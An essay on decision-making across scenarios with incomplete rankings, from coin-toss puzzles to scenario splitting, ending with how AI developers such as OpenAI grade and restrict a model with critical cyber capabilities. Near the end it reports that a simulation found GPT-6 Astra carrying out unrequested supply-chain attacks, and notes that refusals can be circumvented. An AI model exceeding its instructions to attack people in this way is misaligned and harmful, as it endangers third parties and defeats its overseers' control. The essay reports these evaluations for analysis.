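|---|---|---|
| Heads | General API (90, 40, 60) | Hold with grant (31, 66, 91) |
| Tails | Hold (30, 65, 90) | General API with grant (91, 41, 61) |

The right envelope seems the obvious choice because both offer an even chance of each contract and the right one adds a grant. But the developer knows that, however the coin landed, the right envelope's contents aren't better than the left's. If the coin landed heads, the developer would be comparing the general API with hold plus a small grant, and one point isn't enough to rank them.

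Hare considered a principle he called Recognition, which says you may take either of two options if you prefer neither option's outcome in any possible state. It permits the developer to take the left envelope. This conflicts with stochastic dominance, which requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some. The right envelope meets this condition, so stochastic dominance requires the developer to prefer it.

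*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody, 2019) reports that Hare cautiously favoured Prospectism, the view that you should choose the option with the best prospects, meaning the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Others had criticised this view for sometimes requiring a choice that can't turn out better than the alternatives in any state of the world. Doody thinks their arguments are too quick, but raises other difficulties for Prospectism. The case for the right envelope seems stronger here, because swapping heads and tails in its column would make it better than the left envelope in both rows, and it is hard to see why the labels on a fair coin should matter.

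### Marbles and matchsticks

Lederman describes a harder case, in which swapping the sides of the coin makes no difference. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She always wants more of each, the tenth marble is worth about as much to her as the fourth, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she owns and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which trade she makes.

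On average, Mira would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she doesn't prefer either possible result of the toss to what she has. Under the principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Mira would get one trade or the other, not the average, so it would be strange for her to want the coin toss.

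However, some standard assumptions imply that she should want it. Lederman shows this with a game with four equally likely rolls.

| Roll | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles |

Mira should be indifferent to the original game, because it combines a fair bet in matchsticks with a fair bet in marbles. So she should prefer the improved game to what she has. In the improved game, rolls 2 and 3 both give her four marbles, with an even chance of losing four matchsticks or none. Only the matchsticks vary, so she should consider this exactly as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks for certain. Likewise, rolls 1 and 4 together are exactly as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. Replacing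 each pair of rolls with the equivalent trade turns the improved game into the coin toss, so she should prefer the coin toss to what she has.

Those replacements rely on Independence, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them you prefer. It is closely related to the substitution condition in French's axioms, which French applies only within a scenario. Independence, Negative Dominance, and the assumption that preferences like Mira's are rational cannot all hold.

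Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that a fairly strong theory can keep Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance if it gives up Independence. He isn't fully satisfied with this, because he would like an explanation of why Independence fails for a risk-neutral person. He is also uneasy about keeping Independence, since Mira would then have to want the coin toss for some reason other than what she might win.

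Ranking gambles by their average result can have even stranger consequences. Suppose a game gives Mira a 55% chance of nothing, a 22.5% chance of gaining nine marbles and losing three matchsticks, and a 22.5% chance of losing three marbles and gaining nine matchsticks. On average she gains 1.35 of each, so this method ranks the game above a certain gain of one marble and one matchstick. But if she can't rank either of the mixed outcomes against the certain gain, the game has no outcome she would prefer to it, and more than half the time she gets something worse.

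The developer faces a similar puzzle with the reduced-capability API. It can't rank the API against any of the other three options, yet drawing lots among those three has higher expected utility than the API in every scenario. Negative Dominance implies that the lottery isn't better. But the developer has a reason to favour the lottery that Mira lacks. She will care about both her marbles and her matchsticks whatever she wins, whereas the developer may face only one of its scenarios, and the lottery has the advantage in whichever one that is.

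The reason the options are unranked also matters. If there is a correct exchange rate that nobody has worked out, the developer knows that at least one of the other three options is better than the reduced API at that rate, but not which one. If there is no correct rate, the developer can't infer that any particular alternative is better, and the reduced API is easier to defend.

### Two careers and two people

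*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) makes a related argument that many incomplete rankings of outcomes are mistaken. It starts with someone choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither life seems better, and a slightly better artist's life still wouldn't be better than the banker's. The paper then supposes that a coin toss will decide two people's careers.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
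|---|---|---|
| First | One artist, one banker | The same two careers, with the people swapped |
| Second | Two artists with slightly better lives | Two bankers |

In the first lottery, each person has an even chance of being an artist or a banker. In the second, each has an even chance of being a slightly happier artist or a banker. The second lottery is better for both people, so it seems better overall. But none of its possible outcomes is better than any possible outcome of the first, because in every comparison someone exchanges an artist's life for a banker's or the reverse. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the second lottery can't be better.

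Tarsney and colleagues argue that we end up ranking outcomes in a circle if we call two happier artists better than an artist and a banker because one person gains and the other's life is no worse. They prove similar results for whole populations, so the argument also applies to people who can compare individual lives but can't say how much total welfare to give up for equality. An egalitarian might instead deny that a lottery is better overall whenever it is better for each person, because its outcome may leave people more unequal.

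According to Tarsney's publication list, the *Philosophical Review* has accepted the current version, now titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Its abstract claims to rule out "many forms" of incompleteness. The 2024 version suggests that people who still believe in incomparable outcomes would do best to reject Negative Dominance, particularly if they think of incompleteness as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. A developer that regards its scenario weights as indeterminate could reject it and then rank the lottery above the reduced API while leaving the three options in the lottery unranked.

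The argument applies most directly to scenarios that represent stakeholders, because an option that gives every group better prospects has a claim to be better overall. It is less persuasive for marbles and matchsticks because, as Lederman points out, dimensions of value don't have interests in the way that people do.

Lederman thinks his puzzle should make us only somewhat more confident that rational preferences have to be complete. If Mira knew that neither of two options was better for her and that nothing else was at stake, she would have good reason to ignore us if we told her to form a preference anyway. He also suggests that the trouble may lie in how we compare gambles. We can compare two bundles of one-dollar bills by counting them, and disagreement about what a casino bet is worth gives us no reason to doubt the count. Similarly, a developer might find lotteries over its options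 hard to rank without concluding that the options themselves have a hidden order.

### How a board can use an unfinished ranking

If rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, the board has to use judgement to choose among the options left unranked. French has long held that an analysis should inform a decision maker's judgement, not replace it. French and Argyris compare decision analysis for an individual with psychotherapy, because the analyst uses probabilities and utilities to make the client think hard about the problem. The resulting ranking guides the client towards an action.

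French and Argyris describe decision conferencing, a method for groups. A facilitator builds a provisional model with the group and then varies the numbers to explore the members' differences. Nobody treats the model as a record of what the group believes. The group usually reaches a shared understanding and agrees on a way forward, although French and Argyris admit that loyalties, old favours and other matters unrelated to the decision may influence the outcome.

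In the developer's case, a facilitator could begin by setting aside disputes that can't change the choice. Two directors who disagree about whether open weights should score 60 or 65 under cyber misuse don't need to settle it, because the general API and trusted access dominate open weights at either score. The facilitator could then replace an argument about whether biological risks "matter more" with the inequality for trusted access and the general API. Directors who can't name an exchange rate may still know whether 40 biological points are worth more than 20 cyber points and 15 accident points together. If they don't, they can choose between the two options for reasons the analysts left out, such as a promise to customers or the ease of reversing the decision later. They should check that the scores don't already include those reasons, or they will count them twice.

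Judgement can also override careful analysis. French and Argyris describe Britain's search for a place to bury its nuclear waste. A government committee used many decision-analysis techniques and consulted widely. It advised building an underground facility only where a local community volunteered, and the government agreed. In Cumbria, a careful formal debate produced a fairly positive view of volunteering, but the decision was then delayed by several months. Anti-nuclear groups kept campaigning during that time, and the community decided not to volunteer. People will disagree about whether the delay spoiled a sound process or gave residents time to think.

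French and Argyris acknowledge that they have little evidence about which ways of deliberating work best, such as whether to put stakeholders with conflicting values in one workshop or several. The view that analysis informs judgement therefore doesn't tell a board how to judge well, and a director with a favourite option could use it to justify choosing that option. Written reasons make that harder. If the minutes also list the options the board rejected and the points it gave up in each scenario, later members can check whether a new proposal is worse than one the company has already rejected.

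## Selecting and handling many scenarios

The developer has compared its options in three scenarios, but its staff could probably name dozens of threats, from theft of the system's parameters to automated fraud. Scoring the four options on five criteria for each of 40 threats would require 800 scores. The developer needs a shorter list, but how it shortens the list can determine which option ranks first.

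### How many scenarios people can handle

Stewart and colleagues advise using about four to six scenarios. They think two or three are too few to show the range of uncertainty and how different uncertainties interact. They also suggest keeping the number of criteria multiplied by the number of scenarios below about 30 to 50, so that people can still take in the comparisons. With five scenarios, this means a limit of about six to ten criteria. They call the 30 to 50 limit a conjecture and cite no experiment to support it. They allow more scenarios for studies that last weeks or months, such as major reports to government.

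The limit does not account for the number of options, which also adds to the work. Goodwin (2019), in *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method based on ranks*, calculates that comparing four options on four criteria in four scenarios takes 64 scores and 4 weights. If the weights differ between scenarios, 16 are needed, making 80 judgements in all. According to Goodwin, Montibeller and colleagues found the number of judgements large in both of their 2006 cases, which involved an English insurance company and an Italian property developer. These are very different businesses, so the burden probably came from the method.

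Goodwin tested a shortcut in which people only rank things. Within a scenario, they rank the options on each criterion, and then rank the criteria by how much an improvement from the worst option to the best would matter. If there are $n$ criteria and the most important has rank $n$, the criterion with rank $R_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{2R_i}{n(n+1)}.$$

Three criteria therefore get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An option's score is the weighted sum of its ranks.

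Goodwin simulated 250,000 decisions, 10,000 for each of 25 combinations of 3 to 15 criteria and 5 to 25 options. The shortcut typically picked the same best option as full scoring about 75% of the time. The average loss was about 2% to 4% of the gap between the best and worst options, because a wrong choice was often a close second.

The simulated decisions had no scenarios, so the test results apply to only one column of a table at a time. If the shortcut picks the best option in each column three times out of four, and its errors are independent, it gets all six columns right less than one time in five. Ranks can also mislead when the gaps between options are very uneven. In one of Goodwin's examples, six options earn $0, $50 million, $75 million, $90 million, $99 million and $100 million, and ranking them treats the last $1 million as worth as much as the first $50 million. Still, a developer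 could use ranks to sort through 40 threats, and then measure utilities properly for the few scenarios it keeps.

### Twelve futures out of 108

Scenario planners often start from uncertainties instead of a list of threats. A common method is to choose the two uncertainties that matter most and are hardest to predict, then combine the extremes of each into four scenarios. For example, a developer might combine how skilled criminals are with how quickly hospitals patch their software, but the four scenarios would leave out every other uncertainty.

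Ram, Montibeller and Morton (2011), in *Extending the use of scenario planning and MCDA for the evaluation of strategic options*, proposed a way to include more. (MCDA stands for multi-criteria decision analysis.) They tried it with an agricultural expert on the question of how Trinidad and Tobago could make its food supply more secure. The expert settled on five uncertainties:

- the severity of natural disasters
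- regulation in supplier countries
- the world economy
- demand for safe food
- the cost of farming inputs.

The method sets the limits of each one by working backwards. It starts with the best and worst results one can imagine on each objective, stretches them as far as is plausible, and then identifies what could cause them.

Ram and colleagues had five uncertainties with two or three levels each, which gave 108 possible combinations, and they kept 12. Two of these are the best case, with every uncertainty at its best level, and the worst case, with every uncertainty at its worst. Five more each change a different uncertainty in the best case to its worst level, and the last five each change a different uncertainty in the worst case to its best level. The method gives $2q + 2$ scenarios for $q$ uncertainties, so ten uncertainties need only 22.

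Changing one thing at a time made weaknesses easy to find. Promoting farming to young people, one of the five options, did worst when natural disasters were severe and everything else went well, which suggested adding a disaster plan. At the time, the government was putting most of its effort into very large farms growing high-value crops. That option fell short of the best option in every scenario, and the size of its shortfall varied more than any other option's.

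The expert tired of the repeated questions after about the seventh scenario. The study's three criteria and 12 scenarios were within Stewart and colleagues' limit, but by Goodwin's count they required 180 scores and 36 weights.

Ram and colleagues converted shortfalls into dollars to compare them across scenarios. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every scenario, which is doubtful when the world economy is growing in some and not in others. They then looked for options with little or no shortfall in many scenarios. But their method puts each uncertainty at its worst level in six of the 12 scenarios, however likely that level is. How often an option does well therefore depends partly on how they built the set of scenarios.

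Ram (2012), in *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, later tested this way of choosing scenarios in a simulation. Each simulated decision had five or seven uncertainties with three levels each, giving 243 or 2,187 possible scenarios. Ram ran each of 256 combinations of settings 100 times and applied six decision rules to seven sets of scenarios. Ram then measured how much utility each choice lost compared with the best option under a standard that used all the scenarios.

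The set that changes one uncertainty at a time did worse than scenarios drawn at random. A set of one best case, one worst case and one business-as-usual case also did badly. Cautious rules did better with a cluster of the most damaging scenarios than with random ones. Losses fell very little once a set included more than about 30% of the possible scenarios, and the differences between the rules were small.

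Averaging over the scenarios gave the lowest losses, but Ram acknowledges that the simulation's standard is itself a weighted average, which may put other rules at a disadvantage. The simulation also used one utility scale for all scenarios and assumed that analysts had listed every possible scenario. Its results are therefore a reason to be wary of relying on a few extreme cases, but they don't show how to choose scenarios when the scales differ or the list is incomplete.

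### Short sketches and full stories

Writing a dozen full scenario stories takes a long time, so Ram also tested whether short sketches would be enough. In a pilot experiment, 78 students at the London School of Economics who had learned decision analysis evaluated possible careers. Thirty had no scenarios, 30 read four short sketches, and 18 read four longer narratives. The students with scenarios took 22.7 minutes on average, compared with 31.0 for those without.

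Ram found no clear difference in how the students rated the information they received or the range of possibilities they considered. Those who read narratives rated the process lower for helping them improve the options (2.72 out of 5, against 3.07 for students without scenarios), but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

The time saving is less impressive than it looks, because Ram subtracted the time needed to read the scenarios, which other students had written beforehand. The measure's definition also refers to the time for one scenario, so students with four scenarios may have spent longer in total. The thesis gives the narrative group's mean satisfaction as 2.72, which seems to be a misprint, since the means for the sketch group (3.23) and for both groups together (3.21) imply about 3.18. Ram suggests reasons why narratives might make people less satisfied,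 but the two groups may have been about equally satisfied.

Ram also worked with three public-sector decision makers in Trinidad and Tobago on decisions about infrastructure priorities, the choice of farm products and the sale of a port. They found the method useful for organising the problem and thinking of better options. They had mixed reactions to the number of scenarios and needed more help with unfamiliar ones, and regret seemed too cautious a measure in at least one case. Ram had looked for cases in which people already wanted a more analytical approach, so their approval is weak evidence that others would like the method.

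### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Another way to shorten a list is scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in 2010. Analysts simulate one plan thousands of times with different assumptions and mark the runs in which it fails. They then use an algorithm to find a short description that fits most of the failures, and use that description as a scenario.

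Suppose the developer simulates 1,000 hidden faults under trusted access, and the result falls below an acceptable level in 120 of them. The algorithm finds that 90 of these failures involve a fault that acts at least once a week and leaves no trace for ten days. This description fits 110 runs in total, so it covers 75% of the failures (90 of 120), and 82% of the runs that fit it are failures (90 of 110). Analysts want both percentages to be high and the description to be short, but improving one often makes another worse. For instance, a longer description might exclude the 20 successful runs but also some of the failures.

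The analysts chose which faults to simulate, so the 120 failures don't mean that trusted access has a 12% chance of failing. If they let faults stay hidden for twice as long, the share of failures would probably rise. The developer also needs to search for failures of every option. If it looked only for faults that defeat trusted access, the scenarios would make trusted access look bad and could miss failures of hold and the general API.

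Scenario discovery is part of robust decision making, an approach that came largely from the RAND Corporation. In *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, Dent, French and Zachary argue that the approach differs from traditional analysis mainly in emphasis. They think its chief benefit is efficiency, because analysts can discard an option that does badly enough in some scenarios without evaluating it in all of them. But it requires close contact between analysts and decision makers, which is difficult when they work for different organisations. An AI developer may have more difficulty with the simulation. Engineers might be able to build a credible simulation of software faults, but a model of whether someone with some laboratory training could make a pathogen would probably be little better than a guess.

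### Dividing one scenario into two

However the developer draws up its list of scenarios, someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Suppose the accident team says the hidden fault might affect either how the system reads instructions or how it uses software tools, and asks for a separate scenario for each. Every option scores the same in both as it did in the original accident scenario, so the split adds a fourth column to the table without adding any information about the options.

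Splitting the accident scenario in two removes the cycle that majority comparison previously produced. Hold now beats the general API in three of the four scenarios and ties with trusted access, which loses to the general API, so hold is the only option that no other option beats. The cyber team can make the general API the only unbeaten option by separating attacks on banks from attacks on hospitals, and the biosecurity team can do the same for trusted access by separating two kinds of pathogen.

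| Scenario split in two | General API against trusted access | Trusted access against hold | Hold against general API | Unbeaten option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | None |
| Accident | 3–1 | 2–2 | 3–1 | Hold |
| Cyber misuse | 3–1 | 3–1 | 2–2 | General API |
| Biological misuse | 2–2 | 3–1 | 3–1 | Trusted access |

If the accident team splits its scenario into three, hold beats every other option outright. Once a team has more scenarios than all the other teams combined, its ranking of the options decides every comparison.

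Most rules that add or multiply across scenarios have the same weakness. Counting the accident scenario twice in an equally weighted sum has the same effect as doubling its scores, which, as we saw, ranks "hold" first. Normalising the columns prevents rescaling from changing the result, but splitting a scenario can still change it.

| Rule | Winner with three scenarios | Winner with accident counted twice |
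|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | Trusted access | Hold |
| Borda count | General API and trusted access tie | General API and hold tie |
| Range-normalised sum | General API | Hold |
| Nash's product, references of 0 | Trusted access | Hold |
| Maximin | Trusted access | Trusted access |
| Hurwicz's rule with $\alpha = 1/2$ | General API | General API |
| Minimax regret | General API | General API |

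One remedy is to give each family of threats a fixed share of the vote, divided among its scenarios. The two accident scenarios would then get half a vote each, and the original cycle would return. But the board still has to define the families. If it chooses two, misuse and accident, then cyber and biological misuse get half a vote each and accident gets a full vote. Hold then beats the general API by 1½ votes to ½ and ties with trusted access, so it is again the only unbeaten option, even though no scenario has been split.

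Fixed shares still help, because the board has to argue openly about how much each family should count. A team can then split its scenario to show more detail without gaining influence. Splitting is often sensible. If a fault in a banking system and a fault in a chemical plant would favour different options, a single accident scenario hides a difference that the developer needs to know about.

### Rules that ignore duplicates

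Milnor included resistance to splitting among his conditions for choosing in a game against nature, under the name column duplication. It requires that adding a column identical to an existing one leaves the order of the options unchanged. The rationale is that someone who knows nothing about how likely the columns are shouldn't treat their number as evidence. The equally weighted sum fails this condition, but maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret meet it because repeating a column doesn't change an option's highest score, lowest score or largest regret.

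In 1972 Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that much follows from ignoring duplicate scenarios when three other conditions also hold. Renaming the scenarios must make no difference, an option that does at least as well as another in every scenario must be at least as good, and the choice must stay consistent when options are removed from the list. A small example on a common scale shows the consequence.

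| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| R | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When we compare only P and Q, scenarios 2 and 3 are duplicates, so we can drop one of them. P then scores 100 and 0, while Q scores 0 and 100. Swapping the names of the two remaining scenarios turns each option into the other, so P and Q must be equally good. Q and R must also be equally good, because swapping scenarios 1 and 3 turns one into the other. P is therefore as good as R, even though R also scores 100 in scenario 2.

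Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, under any decision rule that meets their conditions, only an option's best and worst scores can matter. Doing well in most scenarios does not help an option unless it changes one of those scores. Option R even dominates option P, so a developer using such a rule should remove dominated options first.

Their result offers little help to a developer without a common scale, because swapping the names of two scenarios treats 100 points in one as equal to 100 points in the other. Some methods need no common scale and ignore exact duplicates. They include dominance, letting one scenario decide, setting an acceptable level in each scenario, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's comparison of fractions. Each has a drawback we have already seen.

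Splitting a scenario can still affect a rule that ignores exact duplicates, because the parts usually differ. For example, the accident team might divide its scenario into two equally likely cases based on how soon someone notices the fault.

| Option | Noticed early | Noticed late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| General API | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Trusted access | 65 | 25 | 45 |
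| Hold | 92 | 88 | 90 |

The averages equal the original accident scores. But trusted access's lowest score falls from 45 to 25, while the general API's is still 40, so maximin now picks the general API. The accident analysts had already included late discovery in their expected utilities, and splitting the scenario undid their averaging. Someone who wants a cautious rule to reject an option can therefore keep dividing a scenario until the option scores very low in one part.

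We can also question whether a rule should always ignore duplicates. If the developer had good reason to think its scenarios were equally likely, two scenarios with the same results would together deserve twice the weight of one. Milnor's condition is for people who have no idea how likely the scenarios are. Most developers know a little more, though not enough to treat every threat on a list as equally likely.

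### What "best in most scenarios" means

After the accident team splits its scenario into three, hold comes first in three of the five scenarios. The developer could truthfully announce that holding the system back is best in most scenarios. A reader would probably infer that hold is likely to be the best choice, which doesn't follow.

Overlap between scenarios makes it harder to interpret a claim that an option is best in most of them. Suppose one option ranks first under both cyber misuse and accident, and another ranks first under biological misuse. Cyber misuse and accident each occur in 30% of possible futures, but they occur together in 25%, so at least one occurs in 35%. Biological misuse occurs in another 40%. The first option is best in two of the three scenarios, but those two cover a smaller share of possible futures (35%) than biological misuse does (40%).

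The table also doesn't show which option is best when two scenarios occur together. Under cyber misuse, for instance, the developer can cut off an API customer who attacks people, but it may not know whom to cut off if a hidden fault has also disabled its monitoring. An option could rank first in each of two scenarios but last when both happen, so analysts should treat any combination that seems reasonably likely as a separate scenario.

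Missing scenarios are a more serious problem. Dent and colleagues point out that in 1990 the web barely existed, and that few people outside science fiction imagined how much would come to depend on it. Scenarios written that year for 2020 would probably have left it out, so counting how many of them favoured a plan would not have shown how the plan would do in a world with the web.

The developer's table leaves out a quiet period in which no threat appears. Suppose the analysts add one and score open weights at 95, the general API at 85, trusted access at 50 and hold at 10. The general API then no longer dominates open weights. Adding a missing scenario can undo dominance, although splitting a scenario into identical copies can't. The developer rejected open weights using a list that contained only threats. That may be enough for comparing defences, but if the developer is choosing a release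 policy, the list should include the quiet period.

### Four scenarios for British energy

Ofgem faced this problem. National Grid had developed four Future Energy Scenarios, which the energy industry used for almost all its decisions. Dent and colleagues thought four scenarios might be enough for deciding how much generating capacity to secure a few years ahead, but "quite inadequate" for infrastructure whose effects might last 40 years or more. National Grid had not designed the scenarios mainly for regulators, and two did not meet Britain's legal targets for cutting carbon emissions.

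The report recommends two sets of scenarios. The core set covers the likely futures, and analysts study it in detail to find good options. The second set covers less likely futures, especially ones in which something goes wrong, such as nuclear power becoming unavailable. Analysts can treat these roughly, sometimes without numbers, because they are meant to expose weaknesses in the options that did well in the core set. French co-wrote both this advice and the earlier recommendation of four to six scenarios. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because most of the extra scenarios need much less work.

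Dent and colleagues were especially uneasy about "least worst regret", the energy industry's name for minimax regret. Its supporters regard it as objective because nobody has to say how likely each scenario is. Dent and colleagues reply that the choice of scenarios determines the result, and that usually only a few extreme scenarios matter. Analysts who have little contact with the decision-maker may have chosen those scenarios. They also point out that the rule needs a common scale.

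Minimax regret ignores duplicate scenarios, but it can also ignore many distinct scenarios that favor the same option. In the running example, the general API wins with a maximum regret of 40 points, against 45 for trusted access. If the analysts add ten scenarios in which trusted access comes first and the general API is 35 points behind, the general API still wins, even though trusted access now does better in 11 of the 13 scenarios. A single added scenario in which the general API falls 46 points behind trusted access would reverse the result.

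Dent and colleagues also noticed that some people wrongly assume an option deserves consideration only if it comes first in some scenario, which can lead them to invent scenarios just to get more options onto the list. A good compromise may never come first. For example, the redesigned trusted access that met every acceptable level didn't come first in any scenario.

Dent and colleagues suggest giving decision makers a tool to try different scenario weights and see when the best option changes, instead of an automatic rule. Analysts would first need to check that the utility scales match. The report bases its advice on argument and experience, and does not repeat one of Ofgem's decisions with more scenarios to see whether the outcome would have changed.

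### Whether the decisions were any better

Ram wrote in 2012 that nobody had systematically assessed how the different ways of combining scenarios with decision analysis affect the quality of decisions. Ram's own work and Goodwin's test filled only part of that gap. Ram measured how long people took and what they thought of the process, and both Ram and Goodwin used simulations that compared choices with an ideal built into the model. Neither tracked the outcomes of real decisions. Ram doubted that such a study could show much, since the success of a strategic decision depends on many things besides the method.

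Researchers could measure how often people wrongly compare scores from different columns, and whether two teams given the same threats would draw up similar scenarios. Neither Ram nor Goodwin measured these. Researchers could also test the effect of splitting a scenario by giving two groups of managers the same information about the developer's options, dividing accident into two scenarios for one group only, and seeing whether that group chose hold more often.

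## How AI developers decide across several kinds of threat

AI companies already make decisions like the imaginary developer's, and several publish rules for making them. OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are unusually well documented. It released one model with some functions restricted, held back the next, and published many of the test results behind the first decision.

### A separate grade for each threat

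OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Even a serious threat therefore doesn't qualify if nobody knows how to measure it.

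In each category, a model can reach a High or a Critical level. In biology, High means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical means it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or do all the engineering without human help. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working programs to exploit them, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

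OpenAI defines these levels separately for each category, so they aren't a common scale. A person could reasonably think that helping novices with a known pathogen (High) is worse than writing new browser exploits (Critical).

The three grades resemble the columns of the developer's table, but they apply to a model, not to ways of releasing it. OpenAI also doesn't describe its method as SFDA. Each grade determines how strong the safeguards must be. A Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the overall judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch.

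The published framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a document that relates it to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still using the same categories and levels for the models it released in November.

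*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes similar triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company tightens its safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but the policies are "siloed by hazard category" and can miss overlapping scenarios. Mengesha's examples include a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in a biology laboratory, and a model that copies itself to outside computers but then fails to improve itself. The companies have no explicit trigger or response for such cases.

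The companies differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before launching such a model. Meta's February 2025 framework was closer to pass or fail, since Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable even one of its listed threat scenarios. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become less strict. According to Semafor, the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its decision depends partly on what competitors do as well as on how dangerous the model is.

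The safety and security chapter of the EU Code (2025) explicitly requires companies that sign it to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. If "overall" means only that each risk has passed separately, they don't need a common scale. But if several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable total, they have to decide how an increase in cyber risk compares with an increase in biological risk, which requires a common scale.

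### Test results in different units

The tests behind Astra's grades measure very different things.

| Level tested | What Astra had to do | Result | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Answer questions about virology experiments | 55.8% correct | 31% |
| Biology, Critical | Predict how well altered virus shells package their DNA | Correlation of 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Biology, Critical | Predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, and in their hosts | Error score of 13.13 (lower is better) | 9.40 |
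| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser | Success after 41 hours | – |
| Self-improvement, High | Debug 41 problems from real research experiments | 78% solved | Higher than 78% |

Each threshold helps OpenAI interpret a single test, but dividing the scores by their thresholds would not make them comparable. Astra scored 80% above the threshold for virology and 12% below the one for virus shells. The virology threshold is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored, while the virus shell threshold reflects guidance from experts about what would be worrying. Nobody chose the thresholds so that scoring 10% above one would be as bad as scoring 10% above the other.

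OpenAI also has to combine tests within a category. It ran four tests for the High level in biology and counted how many of Astra's scores exceeded their thresholds. The raw scores did so on two tests. Astra scored 63% on a third, which covered practical laboratory knowledge and had a threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%, which put three of the four tests above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. This seems sensible, because a model that can answer but refuses might answer after someone finds a way around the refusal. Counting tests has the same weakness as counting scenarios, because adding a near-copy of one test changes the tally.

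Two measurements by outside researchers are easier to compare by mistake because both are percentages. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that 5.2% of novices using language models completed a laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of those using only the internet. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported how often models in a simulation carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

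Language models were associated with a drop of 1.4 percentage points in the first study, while moving to the newer model was associated with a rise of 22.9 points in the second. One figure is a share of people and the other a share of simulated runs, and neither is the probability of a disaster, so they don't show that cyber risk matters more than biological risk or that biological risk is negligible. The laboratory study also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much Astra would help.

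Analysts could still use the laboratory study when estimating how likely a poorly trained attacker is to succeed, and the simulation when estimating how often a system will exceed its instructions. They would use these probabilities to calculate the expected utilities within each scenario in the developer's table, but would still need an exchange rate to compare the columns.

### GPT-6 Astra: a release with restrictions

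On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later.

Cyber harm was the threat that led to the restrictions. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours, it had found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the higher rating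 even though Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI identified two ways this ability could cause severe harm. Criminals might use the model to attack others, or the model might attack someone without any criminal involved. The developer's table lists these as separate scenarios, cyber misuse and accident. OpenAI covers both with a single cybersecurity grade but uses partly different safeguards for each.

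OpenAI gave ordinary customers a version of Astra that refuses most requests to write exploits. A few testers had access to the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is really dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for these exploits without the programme and 92% with it. For requests to test a network by attacking it with permission, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra completed only 3.5% even with the programme.

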